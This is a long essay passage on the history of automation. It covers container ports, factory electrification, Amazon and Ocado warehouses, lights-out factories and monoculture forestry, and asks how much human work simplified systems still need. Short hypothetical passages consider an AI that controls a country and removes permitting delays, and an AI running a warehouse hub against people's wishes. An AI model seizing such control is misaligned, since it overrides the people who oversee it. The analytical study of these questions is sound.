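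Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, tried to measure how containers affected trade, using data for 1962 to 1990. Because countries opened their first container ports in different years, and some goods, such as crude oil, do not fit in containers, they could compare trade in suitable and unsuitable goods before and after countries adopted containers. In a 2013 version of the study, they estimated that containers raised trade between industrialised countries by about 320 per cent within five years of adoption and 790 per cent within 20.

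These figures may be too high, because governments tend to build ports where they expect trade to grow, and comparing types of goods only partly corrects for that. More than half of the estimated increase came after the fifth year. A container port is of little use without another at the other end of the route, and manufacturers needed time to move their factories to places that cheap shipping had made practical.

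Opponents in the old ports could delay containers locally but not stop them. At Tilbury, on the Thames, a union ban that began in 1968 kept most containers out of the new berths for about two years. Ships could instead use Felixstowe, a small port outside the national dock labour scheme. In *The Box That Shrank the World*, Levinson writes that the container destroyed the economies of ports from Liverpool to Brooklyn. McLean and his rivals could proceed without those ports' consent, but they needed other ports, railways, customs officials and customers to accept the change.

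### Automated terminals

Port engineers have since tried to remove many of the remaining drivers and crane operators. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reviewed the results in *Container Port Automation*. It found 53 terminals with some automation, which together had about 4 per cent of the world's capacity, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). None was fully automated. Most of the automated equipment worked in the yard, where containers wait in stacks. Only a few terminals had automated the trip between yard and quay, and none had completely automated the cranes that load ships, according to Freight News.

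The yard is the easiest part of a port to simplify, because the operator can fence it off and mark every position. Ships are harder because they move with the water, can arrive late, and have lashings on deck that people usually fasten by hand.

The Forum concluded that automated ports were not generally more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location, organisation and specialisation mattered more. According to Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned*, the gains were limited to gateway terminals, which serve the region behind the port, and only where volumes were steady. Such comparisons can mislead, since an owner may automate because land is scarce or wages are high rather than to move more boxes per hour. But the Forum also found no compelling case for automation on handling costs or safety, according to WorldCargo News' *Port automation ‘not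 entirely convincing’, says report*.

One likely reason is that the container had already removed most of the labour. Loading costs had fallen by 97 per cent, which left little for robot cranes to save. The 2021 findings also predate the most capable AI systems, which might reduce the cost of handling exceptions such as a damaged box or a truck in the wrong lane.

American employers report better results. *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025), from the West Coast employers' association PMA, cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Growth in paid hours doesn't show that each container needed less work. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the East Coast employers' group USMX, describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing rail-mounted cranes, and says that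 hours worked rose equally. If so, labour per container did not fall, and the terminal's gain was room to stack more boxes on the same land.

### What American dockworkers' contracts allow

Dockworkers have often accepted new machines in exchange for payment. On the East and Gulf Coasts, shipping lines have paid the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a royalty since 1960 on container cargo that its members do not pack or unpack. The first royalty was $1 a ton, a little under a fifth of the $5.67 a ton that the Ideal X had saved on loading. The union won two more royalties, in 1971 and 1977, and employers still pay all three.

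On the West Coast, a different union agreed to let employers automate terminals from 2008 in return for substantial benefits, according to PMA. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that self-driving vehicles and cranes now replace human operators at a terminal in Long Beach. The ILA's leaders use the southern Californian ports as a warning, and at a 2023 meeting the ILA's president showed a video claiming that automation there had eliminated some 600 jobs, according to S&P Global (2023).

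The ILA's current contract followed a three-day strike in 2024 and runs until 30 September 2030. Until then, employers may not operate ship-to-shore cranes by remote control or open a fully automated terminal, which the contract defines as one "devoid of human interaction". They may run new yard cranes remotely, but they need at least one operator per crane whenever trucks and a ship are being served at once. They may not use AI for clerical work. Even where a gate has cameras and an appointment system, a clerk has to check each truck's details by eye, not from a recording.

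An employer who wants to introduce other technology must notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days. If they don't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, after which it goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. Without extensions, a union local can delay a new machine for up to seven months plus the length of the hearing, but it cannot veto one that the contract doesn't prohibit. Fortune (2025) reported that employers had gained more leeway to modernise, on condition that they hire new workers when they do.

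### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification took longer than containerization, even though factory owners had more control over their buildings than shipping lines had over ports. The first electric motor in a factory probably came into use in 1883. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power capacity for driving American factory machines in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929.

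In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power made up at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving reduced total costs by less than 1 per cent.

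The big gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. This could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups, because a group's motor only has to meet the group's average demand plus a margin, while a separate motor has to meet its own machine's peak. In return, owners could place machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run overhead cranes through the space where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers.

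Engineers understood the advantage in 1901, but it hardly showed in national figures for another two decades. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which History News Network summarises. He wanted to persuade economists that computers might follow the same course.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay partly to the price of electricity, which fell substantially after about 1914, and largely to old factories that still worked. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built single-storey plants with their machines in a line. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

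David and Wright credit motors and also the sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, found slower productivity growth across the whole economy than the older data had shown. Devine's reports from individual factories are better evidence than the national productivity surge that layout mattered, though satisfied customers may have been the most eager to report.

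### A single planner on empty land

Old factories last because their owners have already paid for them. Suppose an old plant costs $80 per unit to run, while a new design would cost $60 per unit to run and $30 per unit to build. The owner keeps the old plant, because $80 is less than $90. Someone without a plant has to pay for a building either way, so they will choose the new design.

This is the best reason to think an AI could rebuild faster than people did. A single planner on empty land would have no old plant to write off, no rival's containers to accommodate and no union to pay. Cam Ranh Bay shows how quickly one organisation can install a complete system when it supplies every part. According to *Potential Impacts of Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, new sites also suit automation because designers can change how the stacking yard connects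 with the piers and gates.

A lone planner would lose the chance to compare box sizes before committing to one, which the quarrel over sizes provided. In 1958, it might have made every crane and ship in the world fit 35-foot boxes, or 24-foot ones, and later found that it had chosen badly. Correcting the mistake would be simpler with one owner, but the cost would rise with every crane built in the meantime.

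Data centres are a good test of how fast such a planner could build, because their owners are rich and in a hurry, often start on open land, and need few people inside once the machines are running. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that one takes two to three years to build and open. But new transmission lines took four to eight years in advanced economies, and waits for transformers and cables had roughly doubled in three years. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant finished in 2023 had taken about five years from its request to join the grid, compared with less than two in 2008.

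The fastest project took much less time than this. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days. But it used a former appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building, and it ran gas turbines on the site because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Local residents and civil rights groups then fought the company over permits and air pollution. The 122 days also exclude the time other companies took to make the chips and turbines.

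Some of these delays come from needing permission, and an AI that controlled a country could remove them. How much time that would save depends on what else is slow. Suppose a building takes two years, its transformers three and its grid connection five, and all three start together. The site opens after five years. Without the wait for the grid connection, it would open after three, when the transformers arrive, and finishing the building faster would not make it open any sooner.

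Transformers are a particularly difficult obstacle. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand, a craft that takes years to learn. An AI that needed to move quickly could train more winders or teach robots to do the job. It could also redesign the grid around smaller standard units that machines can wind, but these would probably waste more electricity and would still need factories that don't exist yet.

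## How much human work remains in robot-first warehouses and unmanned factories

Some processes dominated by machines still use skilled people, such as the workers who wind copper for transformers. Robot warehouses and unmanned factories are good places to measure how much human work remains, because their owners designed the buildings around machines and would save money by removing the remaining staff.

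### How a Kiva warehouse works

In an ordinary warehouse, workers spend much of the day travelling between shelves. Computers often took over keeping track of where things were well before robots arrived. In LSE Business Review, Christopher Elliott describes a grocery warehouse he joined in 2006, where a voice in a headset told each worker which shelf to go to next. The workers no longer had to know the building, but they still had to stack cases of different sizes and weights into a six-foot tower that would stay up when the vehicle turned a corner.

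Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, removed the need for workers to travel by moving the shelves to them. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, by the company's engineers (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008), explains the method. Goods are stored in pods, shelving units about three feet square, on a grid in the middle of the building. Workers stand at stations round the edge.

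When an order arrives, a central program called the Job Manager assigns it to a station and chooses a pod that holds the product. A low robot plans a route across the grid, drives under the pod, lifts it and joins a queue at the station. It turns the pod so that the right side faces the worker. A laser pointer marks the bin. The worker takes out the item, scans it and puts it in a carton, and the robot then parks the pod in any free space. The software keeps pods with popular goods near the stations. Amazon, which now owns the system, says its current robots find their position by reading coded markers on the floor.

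A Kiva robot deals with far less variety than the worker does, because a pod of books looks the same from underneath as a pod of shampoo. Autor counts a repeated physical operation in an unchanging environment as routine because a programmer can write down all its rules. Kiva made carrying goods routine in this sense, but not picking items from the pods.

| Task | Who does it | What the redesign changed |
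|---|---|---|
| Choosing stations, pods and storage places | Central software | The software has a record of what is in every bin |
| Carrying goods | Robots | Every pod has the same underside and the floor is marked |
| Taking goods off shelves and packing them | People | The shelf comes to the worker and a laser marks the bin |
| Restocking shelves | People | The software chooses the bin, and any station will do |
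| Clearing the floor and repairing robots | People | Other robots can drive round the closed area |

Wurman and colleagues estimated the savings for a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day, with two products in each. If a worker picks 500 products an hour, the day's 200,000 products take 400 hours of work, or 25 pickers over a 16-hour day. With older equipment, the same orders might need 75 people to pick, sort and pack. The bookseller would need about 200 robots and would save $2 million a year in wages, at $10 an hour. The estimate leaves out the people who restock the shelves.

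So the redesign could remove two-thirds of this labour without teaching a robot to pick up a book. In practice, pickers using Kiva worked at more than twice the old rate at the office supplier Staples, and filled five to six times as many orders in a small trial at a sweet warehouse.

People also dealt with events the grid wasn't designed for. During one installation, an electrician needed to drive a cherry picker onto the robots' floor to reach the rafters. Staff used the software to close off a large area, and the robots drove around it and kept delivering pods. The software made this exception easy to handle, but someone still had to notice the need and decide which squares to close.

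### A million robots and few arms

Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for about $775 million. By October 2026 it had more than a million robots and 1.5 million workers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*. Most of the robots still move things around. Scott Dresser, a vice-president in Amazon's robotics business, said that month that only several thousand were arms that could pick up goods or packages, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, although Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms during 2026.

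The hardest jobs left are putting goods on the shelves, called stowing, and taking them off again. Amazon's workers were stowing items by hand more than 14 billion times a year when *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) described a stowing robot, part of a system called Vulcan. Human stowers usually make room with one hand and slide the item in with the other. The engineers designed different movements for the robot. One machine hooks open the elastic bands that hold goods on the shelf. Another pushes the existing goods aside with an aluminium plank, and conveyor belts inside its gripper feed the new item into the gap.

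In 100,000 attempts to stow an item in a working warehouse, the robot succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time. In another 9.3 per cent, it couldn't fit the item in but kept hold of it, and so lost only time. The remaining 4.8 per cent left a defect that somebody had to fix, usually an item on the floor. In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

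One person checks the incoming goods, holds back unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds three robots. At these rates, the robots would shelve 672 items an hour, almost three times as many as one person stows by hand. But they would also produce about 38 defects an hour. If each took a person one minute to fix, the output would be about 410 items per hour of human work. At three minutes each, it would be about 230, slightly worse than stowing by hand. The repair times are invented, and the calculation leaves out robot maintenance and the mistakes human stowers make. Still, it suggests that the case for the robots depends heavily on how long their defects take to fix.

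*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a related robot that takes goods off the shelves. Software first examines photographs of each bin and sends the request to a person if the item looks too hard to identify or reach. BTW Media gives figures for 6,561 requests that passed this screening and reached the robot's station between January and March 2025. The robot tried to remove 5,157 items and removed 4,690, which is 90.9 per cent of its attempts but only 71.5 per cent of the requests.

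When the picking robot can't pick an item, a mobile robot carries the whole pod to a human station, which can add to congestion on the floor. Failed picks therefore add work for the mobile robots, the part of the system that was already running well.

### When one simplification gets in the way of the next

Some of Vulcan's difficulties come from Kiva's earlier success. The elastic bands keep goods from falling out while the pods move. Bands that failed to open fully caused 19 per cent of the stowing robot's dropped items, and flung some of them back out of the bin. Amazon also mixes unrelated products in each pod, because this saves space and makes several stations less likely to need the same pod at once. The mixture helps the central software, but an arm may have to find a small toy behind a book.

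Amazon could design its pods for mobile robots because people using two hands can cope with the bands and clutter, but a robot arm needs a different shelf. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, by atomsfrontier, contrasts Vulcan with Amazon's other approach, storing goods in containers that are easier for a robot to pick from. In Amazon's Sequoia system, first used in Houston in 2023, machines bring containers to workers between thigh and chest height. Workers take out the goods that customers ordered, and an arm called Sparrow then gathers the leftover stock into fuller containers. The robot has the easier job because it can choose what to move, while the worker has to find a particular item.

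Amazon has also dropped some of its attempts at automation. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robot arms, as one of Amazon's newest technologies. By 25 February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations, though it said it would keep the underlying technology. A company that tries many designs will abandon some of them, so we can infer little from one cancellation about whether the work can be automated. But it does show that a demonstration, even by a company with Amazon's money and data, is weak evidence that a robot will last in daily use.

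### Who still works in Amazon's most automated buildings

Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, is the best test of what the company can do with a building designed around its newest machines. Amazon says the site has robotics in every main production area and storage for more than 30 million items. BTW Media reports that the company aims to cut the cost of serving customers there by 25 per cent at peak periods, and expects to employ 2,500 people once the site is at full capacity. Another site, which Amazon plans to build in Australia for $536 million, will have over 1,000 employees, according to Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) in *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show*.

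Few of these people look after robots. At one heavily automated warehouse, about 100 of the 2,500 workers (4 per cent) did so, according to a report repeated by Silicon Canals. At Amazon's air hub in Kentucky, workers counted about 160 maintenance staff among 3,600 employees (just over 4 per cent), according to interviews published by Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation. Neither count is official, but both suggest that Amazon employs its large workforce mostly to do work that machines can't yet do cheaply, rather than to supervise the machines.

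Automation does reduce the number of people needed for each package. One worker told the foundation that sorting 50,000 packages at a New Jersey delivery station took 81 workers before Amazon installed new belts and 65 afterwards, a fall of about 20 per cent. The belts eliminated some jobs and created a few minding the machines. A worker in Louisiana said that the automated line there could not read a package if the label was torn or on the wrong side, so people had to straighten packages and remove damaged ones.

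Amazon's average number of employees per facility has fallen to 670, the lowest in 16 years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis described in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*. Robots may not explain all of the fall, because small new depots would also lower the average. Amazon aims to automate 75 per cent of operations and avoid hiring 160,000 people by 2027, according to internal documents seen by the *New York Times* and described by Nusca (2025) in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*.

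Full automation has been slower to arrive than these plans might suggest. In 2019 the director of Amazon's robotic warehouses said the technology was at least ten years from processing a single order without a worker. Amazon executives have since added another decade to that estimate, according to the foundation. Such forecasts may prove too cautious if robot control improves as quickly as other kinds of AI have, but Amazon's experience so far gives little reason to expect that the remaining tasks will soon be automated.

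### Dirty markers and shared floors

People also have to keep simplified floors clear. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project, carried out with Amazon's robotics business, that looked at fallen products, spills, broken robots and dirty floor markers. The project began because informal know-how about when to intervene no longer worked well as the number of robots grew. Robots that follow floor markers don't need to recognise their surroundings, but someone has to keep the markers clean. To let someone in safely, staff may have to close an area much larger than the obstruction. If that area includes a busy lane, pods queue elsewhere and pickers wait.

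Amazon's newer Proteus robots carry wheeled carts through areas where employees walk, although Amazon first used them only around loading docks. An upgraded version can take instructions in plain language, according to Dent (2026), in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Workers no longer have to put requests to move a cart into a special format. Proteus can adapt how it moves, but the carts are still standard, which makes them simpler to hold. One worker interviewed for the foundation feared that Proteus would have blind spots.

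### Ocado and the cost of too few orders

The British online grocer Ocado sells its automated warehouses to supermarkets in other countries. It packs goods more tightly than Kiva does, in crates stacked under a metal grid, with no aisles between the stacks. Robots drive along the top of the grid, lower a gripper and lift out a crate. If the crate they need is fourth from the top, they have to move the three above it first.

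*Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes the job this leaves for a person. A bin holding one kind of grocery arrives, the worker puts the right number into a bag, and the next bin comes. This is easier to automate than picking from Amazon's mixed shelves, because an arm doesn't have to search for the item, but it is still awkward for a robot. In a laboratory version, a soft robot hand had to collect exactly four apples, balls, cylinders or net bags of limes. Whenever it picked up more than the order still needed, it dropped them all back into the pile, whereas a person would have kept the right number.

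Ocado has since put robotic arms on the grid. Its Luton warehouse opened in 2023, and when the BBC visited, 44 arms were handling about 15 per cent of the items. People picked the rest, including heavy bottles of wine. The grid can move a new product once it is in a crate, but engineers have to make sure that an arm can grip the product or send it to a person. Technicians maintain the robots, and dense storage can turn a small fault into a large one. In 2019 a fire that began with a fault in a robot's charging unit destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover.

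The recent closures had commercial causes. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three Ocado warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, which it said had not met its financial expectations. It also said it would take a charge of about $2.6 billion on its automated network. Kroger kept automated warehouses where demand was denser, and in other areas turned to its shops and to delivery companies such as Instacart. In January 2026 the Canadian chain Sobeys said it would close its Ocado warehouse in Calgary, where online grocery shopping had grown more slowly than expected.

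The robots could fill the orders, but there were too few orders to pay for the building (in the earlier cost formula, N was too small for F). A person picking orders in an ordinary supermarket is slow, but the shop already exists and a quiet week costs little. An AI building a plant for its own use wouldn't depend on shoppers' habits, but if the plant paid off only at high volume, the AI would still have to predict how much steel or how many motors it wanted before building it.

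### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the production floor. The best-known one belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer that has used robots to build other robots since 2001. Fanuc has said the machines can run unattended for up to 30 days. Reporters have also described four workers supervising each shift, so the 30 days is probably what the machines can do rather than Fanuc's usual practice. People still design each new model, program the machines for it and repair what breaks. Fanuc also has an unusual advantage because the people building the factory make the robots and know their limits.

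Staffing figures often depend on which workers a reporter counts. Many accounts of a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, describe 128 robots making electric razors and nine people checking quality. A *New York Times* reporter who visited in 2012 found several dozen workers on each shift. That was still only about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China, where people assembled razors by hand.

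Chip plants are a better guide to the difficulty Lee raised in the debate with Cotra. In a modern plant, vehicles hanging from the ceiling carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, so hardly anyone needs to touch them. Yet the chipmaker TSMC said in 2024 that its first three plants in Arizona would employ about 6,000 people directly. So automating the transport of a product can leave a great deal of skilled work in setting up, maintaining and improving the machines that make it, though the employment figure does not measure how much of the workers' knowledge is tacit.

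Robots that learn could eventually take over some of the manual work in less controlled factories. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) tested one that used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot had to move 30 randomly piled bags from a bin into boxes, with a minute for each bag. Sometimes it picked up several bags and dropped one outside the box, or failed to push a bag all the way in. The testers removed the bag after every attempt so that an error could not affect the next one. On a working line, a person or another machine would have to clear up after such errors. Before the final trials, the team also repeatedly collected data and retrained the model, work that a new product might require again.

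### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Carmakers have long used robots to weld and paint car bodies, but people do most of the final assembly, when the wiring, seats and trim go in. Tesla tried to automate much more of this work for its Model 3. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla made only 2,425 in the last quarter of that year.

In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation at Tesla had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The company had already removed a complicated network of conveyors that didn't work. It finally built 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June, helped by a new assembly line in a tent where workers did more of the job by hand.

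One of the failures involved a robot that had to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on top of the battery pack. The mats were soft, and the robot often missed them or put them down wrongly, which stopped the line. People could do the job easily. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise, and stopped fitting them.

The mats show how control over the environment can remove a task altogether, and how easily a designer can miss the chance. Tesla built a robot to fit them before it found out that they were unnecessary. The wider failure owed much to an impossible timetable and to the limits of robots in 2018, so it does not show that final assembly will always need people. But it does show that a company with money, engineers and full control of its building can still misjudge which variations its machines can handle. Workers made up for the machines'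 lack of flexibility within weeks, which would not be possible in an economy without human workers.

### What enters the building

All these sites work better when somebody controls what comes in. At Amazon, a person keeps liquids and damaged boxes away from the stowing robots. Ocado puts one product in each crate, and Fanuc can specify the parts its robots will handle. Such control often leaves someone else to deal with the variation, such as a supplier who inspects the parts or a worker at another station who picks the awkward goods. A company can count this as a success because it cares about its own costs. An AI trying to replace the whole economy would have to handle the rejected cases too, or prevent them earlier.

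Automated sites vary widely in how much human work they still need. A factory that repeats one design may need a few people per shift, whereas Amazon's most advanced warehouses need thousands, because they handle millions of products that other companies chose. Binder's machine economy would be more like the factory in this respect, so Amazon's staffing tends to overstate how many people such an economy would need. Amazon's warehouses are still a fairly good guide to which tasks would be hardest: handling soft or hidden objects, dealing with dropped items, and repair.

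Like Bainbridge's operators, the technicians at Amazon's Kentucky hub matter most when the machines fail. A worker there told the foundation's interviewer that taking their time over repairs would cause "a lot of pain". The interviewer argues that Amazon gave this work to a contractor partly to weaken the technicians' power. An AI running the hub against people's wishes could not weaken it by outsourcing repairs, because the contractor's staff would also want to resist the AI.

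## Whether simplified forests and farms failed by their builders' own standards

Warehouse designers who remove something the robots need usually find out within weeks, but foresters who make a similar mistake may not find out for a century. Forests and farms therefore offer a longer test of Scott's warning that simplified systems depend on what they destroy. They also show who is harmed by simplification. A plantation that feeds no cattle and shelters few birds may still give its owner all the wood he planned for, and an AI whose goals didn't include cattle or birds would rate it a success.

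### How German foresters simplified the forest

Scott opens his book with scientific forestry, which officials developed between about 1765 and 1800, largely in Prussia and Saxony. They feared a shortage of wood and wanted a steady income from the state's forests. Their predecessors had divided each forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. But the plots held very different amounts of valuable timber, so the income was uneven.

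Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a precise count of trees. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes. Subtracting the leftover nails of each colour from the original number gave the count for each size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, contained at each size and age. Using tables of these figures, a forester could estimate the timber in a whole forest without leaving the office.

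The tables worked best for trees that resembled the standard one, so foresters began to grow forests of such trees. They cleared underbrush, dead trunks and fallen branches, and planted a single species in straight rows, usually Norway spruce or Scots pine. These conifers replaced a forest that had been about three-quarters broadleaf. This was Autor's environmental control applied to a whole landscape. The new forest took less skill to manage, because an inexperienced crew could plant, clear and fell it by following a few written rules.

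Peasants immediately lost grazing, food, medicines and much of their firewood, since a tidy plantation contains little dead wood. In 1841 the Rhine Province made gathering dead wood a crime, punishable by up to two years' hard labour in the forest. *Blinded by science* (Lang and Pye, 2000) reports that during the revolutions of 1848 peasants chased forestry officials out of the woods, and farmers near Aachen destroyed spruce plantations.

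The first planting was a great success for the owners. It reversed the decline in the wood supply and produced more uniform timber in less time. A stand might take 80 years to mature, so the success lasted a long time. Scott writes that the trouble became obvious only after the second planting. The first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and growth fell steeply once they had used it up. Trees of one age and species were also more likely to fall together in a storm, and they supported large populations of insects that specialise in them. Foresters tried to replace some of what they had removed by putting up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and introducing ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended.

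### The source of Scott's figure

Scott puts the lost production at 20 to 30 per cent. He took the figure from a 1988 book by the forestry consultant Chris Maser, who was quoting Richard Plochmann's 52-page booklet *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968). Plochmann, a professor in Munich and a district chief in the Bavarian forest service, wrote that pure spruce commonly dropped one or two site classes, which are grades of timber growth, over two or three generations. He equated this drop with the 20 to 30 per cent loss. The passage Scott quotes contains no measurements or estimate of the share of stands that declined. Scott confirmed the general pattern with a forestry professor at Yale, but he does not say that they discussed the figure. Lang and Pye rely on the same booklet, so their account is not independent support.

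Reports of the decline go back at least to 1923, when the forester Eilhard Wiedemann described spruce growing poorly in Saxony's state forests. *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (Powers 1999) reviews the work of later researchers, who found this "spruce sickness" mainly in badly drained lowlands with heavy clay soil. As the channels left there by the roots of the old broadleaf trees slowly filled up, water stood in the ground in wet seasons and kept the spruce roots near the surface, where they dried out in a drought. On better-drained land the sickness did not occur or appeared only where people had already damaged the soil. Powers also cites a 1975 review of the European research, which found that many of the declines were more myth than fact. Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation had generally grown better than the first.

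Plochmann also thought that the first spruces' roots could follow the old root channels deep into the soil, while the second generation's roots met compacted ground and stayed shallow. He and Powers therefore disagree mostly about how common the problem was. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, sides with Powers and blames much of the Saxon decline on planting spruce in places that did not suit it.

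Critics of pure spruce still have a case about the soil. Axer, Kluckow and Wagner (2022), in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*, cite numerous studies in which the topsoil under spruce and pine became more acid and lost nutrients. They examined spruce stands in Saxony's Ore Mountains where foresters had planted small circles of beech about a century earlier. The layer of decaying leaves and needles was in better condition up to about 40 metres from the centre of a beech group. This is good evidence that beech improves the soil under spruce, but the researchers did not measure how much timber pure spruce had lost, and they cite Wiedemann again for the decline in growth. They also point out that overcutting, grazing and the removal of leaf litter had degraded many forests before anyone planted spruce.

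Scott's figure of 20 to 30 per cent is best read as an experienced forester's estimate for stands that declined, not as an average for German forestry as a whole, which may have lost much less.

### Yields over successive plantings

Julian Evans, a British forestry professor, probably has the best records of what happens when foresters repeatedly grow the same tree on the same land. From 1968 he measured plots in the Usutu Forest in Swaziland (now Eswatini), where a company grew a single species of pine for pulp on 62,000 hectares. It felled large areas at once, replanted them every 15 to 17 years, and used no fertiliser on his plots.

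*Evidence of productivity changes*, a review Evans wrote for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, compares these results with those from other countries.

| Plantation | Change in yield | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pine in Swaziland, most of the forest | Little change from first to second planting, then up 11% | Ordinary management, perhaps with some better seedlings |
| Pine in Swaziland, about 13% of the forest | A fall from first to second planting, then no significant change | Soil poor in phosphate |
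| Radiata pine in South Australia | Down about 30% from first to second planting, later above the first | Burning of branches and invasion by weeds, both since corrected |
| Chinese fir in southern China | Down about 10%, then up to 40% more | Removal and burning of organic matter, and soil erosion |

The Chinese losses would leave the third planting as much as 46 per cent below the first. FWPA's *The extent and causes of decline in productivity* found that blue gum plantations in parts of Australia yielded 25 to 40 per cent less the second time, but that good care of the soil could sustain production. Repeated planting can fail by the grower's own standard, though Evans's third crop of pine shows that it does not always fail.

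The most instructive case is South Australia, where foresters burned the branches left after felling. This cleared the site but destroyed organic matter that held water and nutrients in the sandy soil. A forester reported the decline in 1966, and researchers took until about 1990 to find the causes and show that the industry had corrected them, mostly by leaving the branches on the ground and controlling weeds. As Scott would predict, the growers had removed something they needed, but they put it back without restoring the native scrub.

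A treatment that helps one crop can harm the next, so the first harvest can mislead a planner. In Louisiana, researchers who broke up the soil with disks before planting pines got a larger first crop. After ten years, the second crop held 56 per cent less wood than the first had for one species and 38 per cent less for another. Powers suggests that the disks had left a compacted layer that roots could not easily get through.

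Foresters often began measuring because they were already worried, so the older studies may exaggerate how common declines are. But nitrogen from the air could be hiding some damage to the soil. Trees across Europe now grow faster than they did 50 years ago, and Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute this to the climate and to pollution that falls on forests, rather than to better forestry.

Evans's review also left out forests that had died back from disease or pollution, so his plots show how well pines grow when they survive to harvest. A uniform forest could do very well on that measure for a hundred years and then lose most of its trees within three years.

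### Mixed forests and the spruce losses since 2018

Powers doubted in 1999 that plantations were especially prone to pests, because he thought outbreaks would be common if they were. He described one serious outbreak, in a large plantation of radiata pine in the Australian state of Victoria. Foresters found a wood wasp there in 1961, and by 1972 it had destroyed about 12 per cent of the saleable wood. The wasp did most harm in crowded stands after dry summers, so Powers blamed late thinning more than planting a single species.

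Central Europe has since had a much larger outbreak of the spruce bark beetle, which bores under the bark to breed. A healthy spruce can drown the first beetles in resin, but a tree short of water makes too little. Beetles that get in release a scent that attracts thousands more. Storms and drought in 2018, followed by two more dry years, weakened spruces over a huge area at the same time. Using satellite images, the German Aerospace Center found that Germany lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover, mostly conifer, between January 2018 and April 2021. This was nearly 5 per cent of the country's forest. Between the national inventories of 2012 and 2022, spruce fell from about 25 to 21 per cent of the forest area.

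Foresters in the Czech Republic felled about 36 million cubic metres of timber in 2020, more than twice what was usual a few years earlier. About 95 per cent of it came from dead or damaged trees. Owners could still sell this wood, but prices collapsed because so many were selling at once. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a report in *Science* about a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares in eastern Germany in 2002, planning to cut and sell the spruce. One of their hillsides was green in 2017 but covered in brambles by 2021.

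These losses count as failures by the planters' own standard, a steady supply of wood. They result partly from a climate that nobody in 1850 could have planned for. Drought killed beeches too, and beetles have destroyed natural spruce forests in the mountains. But beetles that breed in spruce don't attack neighbouring beeches, so a mixed stand would usually have kept some of its trees.

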